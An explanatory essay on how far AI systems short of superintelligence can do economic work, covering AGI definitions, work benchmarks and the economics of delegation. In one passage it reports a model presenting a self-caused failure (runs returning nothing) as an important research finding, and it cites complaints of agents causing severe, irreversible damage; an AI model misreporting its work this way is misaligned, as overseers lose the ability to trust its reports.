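# What AI short of superintelligence could do in the economy

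## What separates today's AI from superintelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do work people do with their minds. Since the early 2020s, its most prominent products have been general-purpose models. A single model can write a program, summarise a contract, read a chart and answer questions about medieval history. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which work through a job in many steps and operate software along the way, without a person directing each step. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time "frontier AI". At the end of 2026, the companies building them include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

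Superintelligence does not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term common, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not meet this definition because it exceeds the best humans only at chess. A system that matched a good professional in every field would also fall short, because it would not greatly exceed the best humans. An intermediate system is any AI from today's best public models up to, but not including, superintelligence. That range is so wide that a forecast about "advanced AI" means little unless the forecaster specifies which part of it they mean.

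### Definitions of AGI

The best-known label for a point in this range is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people have never agreed where that point lies. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition appeals to economists because work has a price, so one can at least imagine adding up the value of what machines could take over. But "most" might refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and the charter contains no rule on whether physical work counts. When OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in April 2026, he offered no definition (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

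*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold with a scale that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, the comparison includes only adults who can write English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, gets the top rating for performance but is still a narrow system. A general system earns a level only by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The rating does not require physical tasks, and it depends on what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses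 it.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned for limits on AI development, uses coarser grades in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He doubts that "human level" means anything precise, because people differ enormously at any given task and a machine will be far ahead on some abilities and behind on others. He keeps the grades anyway because they mark thresholds in AI's effects on society. A human-competitive system performs tasks at an average human level. An expert-competitive system performs most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy, and seldom makes foolish mistakes. Full AGI, which Aguirre also calls superhuman, does roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level without help or oversight. No single person can do that, so it is closer to what a large group of top experts could do together.

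The two schemes line up only roughly:

| Level in Morris and colleagues | Standard on most cognitive tasks | Nearest grade in Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | None |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Human-competitive |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert-competitive |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Full AGI |
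| Superhuman | Better than every person | Full AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues judge that OpenAI's definition fits the Exceptional level best, while many older definitions fit Competent. Two people can therefore both say "AGI" and mean, in one case, a machine as good as the middling professional and, in the other, a machine as good as the top one in a hundred. (The DeepMind authors rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging, partly for their weak mathematics, a rating that says little about the models of 2026.)

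The schemes also disagree about where superintelligence begins. On the DeepMind scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, a general system is superintelligent once it outperforms every human by any margin. Aguirre requires it to outperform collective human expertise, and Bostrom requires it to greatly exceed the best people. A system slightly better than the best lawyer at law, the best engineer at engineering, and the best people in every other profession would be a superintelligence on DeepMind's scale but an intermediate system under Bostrom's definition. Bostrom's intermediate range therefore includes some very powerful machines.

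### Three reference points

Today's systems are at the bottom of the range. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and completes clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model.

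The drop-in remote worker, further up the scale, is an AI that can do a remote employee's whole job with the supervision and context that a human contractor would get. The employer gives it a login, a brief and the names of some colleagues, and does not have to reorganize the work around it. OpenAI's intern falls short of this because somebody has to define its tasks well first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, are "extremely skeptical" that agents could replace workers without careful evaluation and a redesign of the work around them. Even if they are right, the drop-in worker is a useful reference point because it separates what a machine can do from what its employer must do to accommodate it.

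In an essay on Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman describes a stage near the top of the range, which he calls *Intermediate Superintelligence*, when AI begins to modestly exceed human ability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. He means complex, open-ended work, such as designing better AI, rather than the self-contained exercises that make up most tests. Newman wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model, and his view that large software projects were still beyond computers is now dated, though his definition is not. It describes something different from the superintelligence people usually discuss, which Newman says would be to humans as humans are to mice.

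### Why the gap is not one distance

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and when OpenAI launched one model that year, it also announced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, in *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet in the test behind Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released the same year, produced work as good as a paid professional's on only about 16% of ordinary freelance projects. Far more people earn a living from drafting, animation and product design than could prove a new theorem about primes. Researchers call this pattern of ability "jagged", and because of it the distance from today's AI to superintelligence depends on what one measures.

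A frontier model already covers more subjects than any individual. No person can answer questions on tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar in the same minute, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that models match or exceed human baselines on several types of test. But people collectively still have the greater range. The best model on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional assignments from 55 sub-industries, passes 45.9% of them. To identify the gaps, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing ten mental faculties separately, including perception, memory, reasoning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They would compare each result with the scores of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They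 expect that a serious weakness in even one faculty would leave a system unable to do some work that most people can do. Their baseline is also lower than the earlier DeepMind one, which uses skilled adults, so the same system could look superhuman by one measure and mediocre by the other.

Reliability is a weakness of today's AI. People make mistakes too, but a manager learns what a given employee is bad at. AI errors are harder to anticipate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a question that looks much like it. In that paper, small changes in phrasing or formatting are enough to flip the result. Small errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its errors would finish a hundred-step project without a mistake only about 37% of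 the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, simple errors derail agents in multi-step projects.

The length of work that AI can do unaided is growing fast but is still short of what people manage. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures it as a time horizon. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success, and find the task length at which the chance is 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models now have a time horizon of about a working week, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Employees, by contrast, carry projects for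 months or years. Success on week-long test tasks also doesn't mean that AI can do a week of real office work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. Poor judgment probably explains part of the difference. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

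People also learn on the job, though their advantage over AI here has become less clear. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a model acquires new skills only when its developer trains it again, and called learning on the fly an open research problem. Models have since become better at working around this limit. GPT-6 Astra can search its earlier work and keep notes when a job outgrows its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, as seeing a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently the model learns in new settings. But taking notes doesn't change the model itself, while six months on the job changes an employee in ways that a file of notes does not capture, so people keep the advantage for now.

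People's lead over AI is larger in physical work. In February 2026 AI systems could not yet do basic housework through robots, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Robots have improved since then, but none does the range of physical work that an untrained adult can do in an unfamiliar house.

AI has a large advantage over people in speed and in how easily it can be copied. The Center for AI Safety observed that when a model can do a piece of digital art or coding at all, it often takes minutes where a person takes hours. Developers can make it faster still by adding computing power. A firm cannot copy its best engineer, but Newman notes that operators can copy an AI, memories included, so a team of AIs need never wait for the one member with the right expertise. Computing hardware limits how many copies can run. Copying a model also does not improve the quality of its work,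 so a thousand copies of a model that cannot transcribe a song will all transcribe it badly.

### Is AGI a milestone?

Any announcement that AGI has arrived depends on which of the many measures the announcer chose. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI is the wrong thing to wait for because, they argue, its arrival would not be observable and its effects would not be immediate. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had worked and it changed world politics at once.

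Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the available definitions of AGI do not give us a milestone we can observe. OpenAI defines AGI by its impact, which describes the state of the world more than the machine. For example, whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. They say society should not, so the AI could not do the researcher's job however capable it was. Other definitions depend on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, and nobody knows how to observe these well. Most rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to be gradual, with firms and institutions taking decades to absorb it, as they did with electricity and computing. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some well-known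 commentators called it AGI and others saw a marginal improvement. Far stronger models have followed, and there is still no agreed date on which AGI arrived.

Morris and colleagues partly answer this by defining AGI by what a system could do, whether or not it is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can find out what a system could do in real work without deploying it, because no simulation is as messy as the real thing. The difference between METR's week-long tasks and OpenAI's 46% gives their argument some support.

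Their argument counts against a finishing line, but forecasters still need reference points because they have to specify the abilities their predictions assume. Newman wants to know how fast AI will develop, which depends on how much AI of a given ability contributes to building its successors. He cannot estimate that without naming the ability. Burnell and colleagues add that vague terms lead people to overrate or underrate today's tools and leave policymakers with little to plan around. Wage forecasts also depend on what AI can do. If one economist uses "AGI" to mean AI that matches the median professional and another uses it to mean AI that matches the top 1%, their forecasts will differ even if they agree about everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. That also requires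 watching for a particular ability, though they note that definitions of AGI do not capture it.

### Tasks and occupations

We can't tell which jobs an AI could do even from a precise description of its abilities, because machines take over work one task at a time. A task is one unit of work, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks combined in one job. For example, an architect who renovates flats visits and measures the flat, finds out what the owners want and where they disagree, draws a floor plan, tries out furniture layouts and makes realistic images of the new bathroom. She then checks the design against building rules, applies for permits, deals with the builder, inspects the result and is responsible for mistakes such as a wall in the wrong place.

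Automation means a machine replaces a person in a task. If the owners accept bathroom images that a model made on its own, the model has automated the task of making them. Augmentation means a person keeps the task and does it more productively, as when the architect has a model draft six layouts and then reworks the best one. Both can happen in the same office. Neither eliminates the occupation, since someone still has to visit the flat and deal with the builder, and the architect may spend the hours she saves doing more of that.

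This is why a high score on a test of individual tasks is weak evidence that AI can do a whole occupation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examined three tests built from commercially valuable digital work and concluded that even very good results would not show that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Firms also partly decide for themselves how far to move from augmentation towards automation. Morris and colleagues distinguish AI that serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with guidance from a person, and a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the more autonomous roles possible, but the architect could have a system capable of acting as an agent and still prefer to use it as a consultant.

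## How much of a skilled job can AI do unaided?

The architect's floor plan, furniture layouts and bathroom images were a real commission, which a professional completed from a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements. Researchers later gave the same brief and files to several AI models. Of the three models whose results the Center for AI Safety published side by side, Claude Fable 5 did best, but a client would not have accepted its work as finished.

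Tests of AI on work tasks give the best available evidence of how much skilled work it can do alone. Fable 5 scored 16% on freelance projects. On shorter office tasks with complete instructions, experts rated the leading model's work at least as good as a human expert's about three-quarters of the time. None of these tests shows an AI doing an entire skilled job.

### Whole freelance projects

The architecture commission comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 people with long records on the freelancing site Upwork and bought samples of their past paid work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job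 and the work that the professional delivered.

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some very long jobs raise the mean to 28.9 hours. In one of the public examples, the client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, took 30 hours.

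The collection leaves out a lot of remote work, including anything that involves physical labour, conversation with the client or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's position in search engines. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web-based viewer. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

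Three human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so they chose a single overall judgment instead. The evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard. This is limited evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly every AI submission failed when the test was new, and evaluators who failed everything would have agreed every time.

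When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some reports give an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which covered only the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

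The test setup was also more favorable to the models in July. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project and, in the early runs, only one hour on computers with little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. These changes probably account for some of the increase, but not most of it. Brand and Burnham note that the researchers had already extended the time limit and added software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. Fable 5 also scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, though with a larger budget.

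Many of the early failures were basic. Scale Labs found work of amateur quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work, such as truncated videos, in 35.7%. In others, the design of a house differed from one view to the next. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval. The failures of 2026 can be harder to spot. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but close inspection showed flaws in the prongs that hold the stone. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the architect's bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

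The July results do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later. There is reason to expect newer models to do better. Many RLI projects involve computer-aided design software, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for its previous model. But a high score on short design exercises does not guarantee a drawing that a client would pay for, so it is hard to guess how much better, if at all, newer models would do on the RLI.

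### Office tasks with clear instructions

AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). These are the occupations in each sector with the highest total earnings among those that consist mainly of computer work. They include lawyers, nurses, film editors and property managers, and together they earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager prepares a quote for a customer who wants medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes up an insurance claim from two field reports. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

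For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by a model and some by a professional. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. The experts can sometimes guess which work is a model's, since Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts reach the same verdict 71% of the time.

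In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard version of GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 71%, with 50% wins, so it trails the Pro version by three points if ties count and by ten if they don't. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, shows only wins by default. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 contain no GDPval score.

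These results are easy to confuse with those of GDPval-AA, which the testing company Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's tasks. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compares the work of two models, with no human work in the comparison. The judge's choices are used to calculate Elo scores, a type of rating from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. The scores rank the models but don't show whether any of them is as good as a professional. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version of the test. On the usual Elo scale, the judge would therefore prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took far fewer steps, 24 per task against 45, which may partly explain its lower score.

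AI judges can be too lenient to support claims about professional quality. The Center for AI Safety built one for the RLI and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an AI judge is more useful for a ranking like GDPval-AA than for estimating an automation rate.

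APEX-Agents tests AI on files more like those on an ordinary office computer. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI. Its 480 tasks are drawn from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours each. The AI has to find what it needs among duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients. For example, it might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, when the folders also contain material on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from elsewhere. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts, which Brand and Burnham consider reasonable because the facts are fairly objective.

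Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. It would probably do better on typical two-hour tasks in a bank or law firm, because Mercor's reviewers used AI to make the test tasks harder. Brand and Burnham suspect that the awkward set of 79 software tools also lowered the models' scores.

Other companies test AI on routine administration. For AutomationBench, the software company Zapier simulates a small business with customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets, and gives the agent a request that an operations employee might receive. Graders check only the state of the business's data afterwards and ignore what the agent says it did, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The best model on the leaderboard for human-resources tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 43%. Scores from different versions of this test are hard to compare either. OpenAI reports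 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis gives the same model 69% on its own implementation.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The curve behind METR's time horizon comes from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs an agent six times on each and pays skilled professionals to do many of the same tasks. The curve is logistic, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

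p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours. An employer would usually want even higher reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

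A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone deciding what to delegate, knowing which third a job belongs to would be more useful than knowing the average. The horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI itself works.

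METR warns that the task suite behind its public chart can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the suite has few that are hard enough. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the suite in January 2026, counts 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The working-week horizon that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 is well beyond what this suite can measure reliably.

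The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When it moved to the new suite, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so earlier figures for individual models are out of date. All the versions show rapid exponential growth, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than the number of hours for any one model.

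METR's human times overstate what AI could do in an established job. The people it hires come to each task with little background, like a new employee or an outside contractor. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner, so a task that METR records as eight hours may take them much less time. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check. When METR had people judge the work as a whole, the agents' performance dropped substantially.

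### Why one model can pass one test and fail another

In early 2026 GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks and completed 2.5% of the projects in the RLI. It used a higher reasoning setting for GDPval, but that is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gap. The tests themselves differ in several ways:

| Test | Type of work | Average human time | How success is decided | Best score |
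|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many in design and media | 29 hours | Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and other office work in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI judge checks it against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |

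Task length alone does not explain the differences in scores between the three benchmarks. The average RLI project takes a person four times as long as the average GDPval task, and Brand and Burnham give this as one reason for the low RLI scores. But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three and a much lower top score than GDPval. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Length predicts difficulty well in programming, where METR does most of its testing, but poorly across a mixture of animation, music and architecture.

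The format of the work seems to matter more. Most GDPval and APEX-Agents tasks end in text or an office document, which AI models handle well. An RLI project might end in a video, a piece of music or a 3D model, so an agent has to operate professional software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. RLI scores also depend partly on the tools the testers supply. Photoshop does not run on the Linux computers in the test, so agents use a free alternative, and in some early runs they depended on a separate video generator that was bad at rendering text.

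People disagree about how much missing information contributes. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* contrasts GDPval's detailed task descriptions with the underspecified briefs that real freelancers receive. Brand and Burnham, however, describe both GDPval and the RLI as supplying all the necessary information, and the RLI's reviewers asked freelancers for anything that was missing. The argument is more convincing when it is about taste, since a brief can give every measurement of a ring and still leave the designer to decide what makes it attractive. Missing facts do hurt, though. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut down the context in some GDPval tasks, the models did worse. APEX-Agents adds the opposite problem of too much information, where an agent that takes a figure from the wrong client's folder will fail even if its calculations are correct.

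The tests also set different standards of success. In GDPval, an expert ranks the AI's work against a professional's, so the AI can win because the professional's version was mediocre. In RLI, an evaluator also has to decide whether a client would accept the AI's version, and one serious fault can get an otherwise good project rejected. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis counts how often a model meets every criterion for an answer, and GPT-6 Astra does so on 31% of attempts. The same answers would score higher if each criterion earned separate credit.

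### What would a perfect score show?

Even if a model scored 100% on all three tests, Brand and Burnham would still doubt that it could automate whole professions. But they expect that it would change daily work much as coding agents have changed programming, with AI doing most individual tasks and people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking the results.

The tests leave out much of what professionals do. In all three, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. A human professional asks what the client really wants, shows a draft and revises it based on the client's reaction. The tests also lack the context of a real company, such as its policies, strategy and history with a customer. Somebody has already defined the task, collected most of the material and removed private information. Removing that information tends to make the data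 simpler than it would be in practice.

The lack of conversation in these tests can also make AI look worse than it is. A freelancer can usually revise a disappointing first draft, but an AI that fails an RLI project gets no comments from the client. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and continues with other parts of the job while it waits. None of the three tests measures this. If a client answered questions during a test, AI might score higher on some projects but show new weaknesses on others, such as misunderstanding the client.

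AI benchmarks barely cover most occupations. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to a US government database of 923 occupations. Only 208 had at least one task covered by five or more test questions. These included 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations, the highest share of any group, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the low coverage makes it hard to extend results from design or software to the whole economy.

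A drop-in remote worker would have to handle what these tests leave out, with only the supervision and context a contractor gets. Of these tests, the RLI comes closest to putting an AI in a contractor's position, and Fable 5 fell short on about five in six of its projects, even though someone had already prepared the brief and files.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards staff apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but on every task the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures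 as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A new employee might make the same mistake with the limit, but a supervisor who has to check every piece of work for such errors is giving the AI far more attention than a competent contractor would need. The models of late 2026 therefore fall short of a drop-in worker, at least for this organisation's research and design work. Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or learning a house style from examples.

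The study originally included one more task, making basic charts. The researchers removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

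## Which work could intermediate systems take over first?

Making basic charts was an easy job for Epoch's staff to hand over to AI. The data and the drawing software are already on a computer, and the request and the data file contain nearly all the information the AI needs. A colleague can see in a minute or two whether a chart is right, and a bad one wastes little time. Models have also trained on an enormous number of charts and the code that draws them.

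Intermediate systems will probably take over work with these features first, whether or not people find it hard. Most people find it harder to prove a theorem than to choose an attractive ring, but these systems will probably take over theorem proving sooner because a computer can check the proof.

Checking work can take far less time than doing it, or nearly as much. A programmer may need a day to find the bug that crashes a program and ten seconds to see that the program no longer crashes. A lawyer checking that a memo has missed no relevant case may have to repeat most of the research. Fast checking also helps developers train AI, because a model can make millions of attempts at a task and learn from the ones a computer marks as correct. This is one reason models improved so quickly at programming and mathematics.

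A person delegating self-contained work has less background to explain. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval tasks when Patwardhan and colleagues left details out of the instructions, such as where to find a figure in the files. In an office, somebody has to write these details down, which reduces the time saved by delegating.

### When does delegation save time?

Suppose a person would need H hours to do a task. An AI attempt costs a, checking the result costs c, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task from scratch. Measuring everything in hours of the person's time, the expected cost of trying the AI first is

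a + c + (1 − p)H

This is less than H, so delegation pays, when

a + c < pH

Suppose an AI attempt at an eight-hour task takes 0.1 hours. To save time, the AI has to succeed more than about 14% of the time if checking its work takes one hour, and more than 51% of the time if checking takes four. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would save about two hours per task in the first case and waste almost one in the second.

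Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation for the public GDPval tasks, which took a professional 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. They counted an attempt as a success only if an expert preferred it to the professional's work.

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speed-up if nobody checks the work | Speed-up with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
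| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the professional, but the process was only 12% faster once someone had checked the work and redone the failures. GPT-4o made the work slower. Both models are old. GPT-5.2 Pro later reached a win-or-tie rate of 74%, which would raise the speed-up to about 1.8 times if attempts and reviews took as long as they did for GPT-5. Even a model that succeeded every time would raise it to only about 3.6 times, because the person would still spend 109 minutes on each review. Once models succeed often enough, an employer therefore gains more from faster checking than from a better model.

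The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. A person can often repair a disappointing draft instead of starting again, and when experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often called it "acceptable but subpar". Reviewers also get faster with practice, and the comparison leaves out the cost of reviewing employees' work.

Retrying after a failure does not change the threshold. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a person who retries until one works spends (a + c)/p on average, which is less than H under the same condition as before. Retrying does enlarge the gain or loss: with unlimited attempts, GPT-5's speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.39 and GPT-4o's falls from 0.87 to 0.46. In practice, attempts aren't independent. On the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, a second attempt would only have wasted another review.

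The cost of the AI attempt itself used to be small enough to ignore. GPT-5's attempts cost less than a dollar per GDPval task. But the strongest models now work for longer and cost more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task in the company's main set of tests, with the model at its highest effort setting. Other leading models cost between $6.25 and $10.04 per task in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). At the pay rates in the GDPval study, $26.54 buys about half an hour of a professional's time. That hardly matters for an eight-hour job, but on a one-hour job the model would have to succeed about half the time to cover its own cost, not counting the cost of checking its work.

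### Mistakes that nobody catches

So far the only penalty for failure has been lost time, which assumes that the check finds every error. Let u be the probability that the AI's work is wrong and the check misses it, and let L be the damage this does, in hours, on top of the cost of redoing the work. Delegation then pays when

a + c + uL < pH

Suppose the AI succeeds at the eight-hour task 80% of the time and checking takes one hour. If the check catches every error, delegating saves 5.3 hours on average. If 2% of tasks contain an error that the check misses, and each such error does 100 hours of damage, the average saving falls to 3.3 hours. If each does 500 hours of damage, delegating loses an average of 4.7 hours per task, even though the AI is just as capable. People also make mistakes that go undetected, so the AI's error rate should be compared with the person's. If the AI makes fewer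 serious mistakes, delegating can be worthwhile even when it saves no time.

L, the loss from a mistake, varies widely. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents, which an AI model sorted by severity. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, 17.1% a significant cost to recover, and 3.4% severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible damage. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong. But they suggest that a few errors account for much of the damage. An employer who has seen an agent make fifty harmless mistakes still doesn't know how much its worst mistake would cost.

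Small errors add up over a long job, so a system that catches most of its own mistakes can take on much longer jobs than one that doesn't, even if both make mistakes equally often. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting them all right. If the agent, or some software around it, catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the result, neither of which is quite true of real work.

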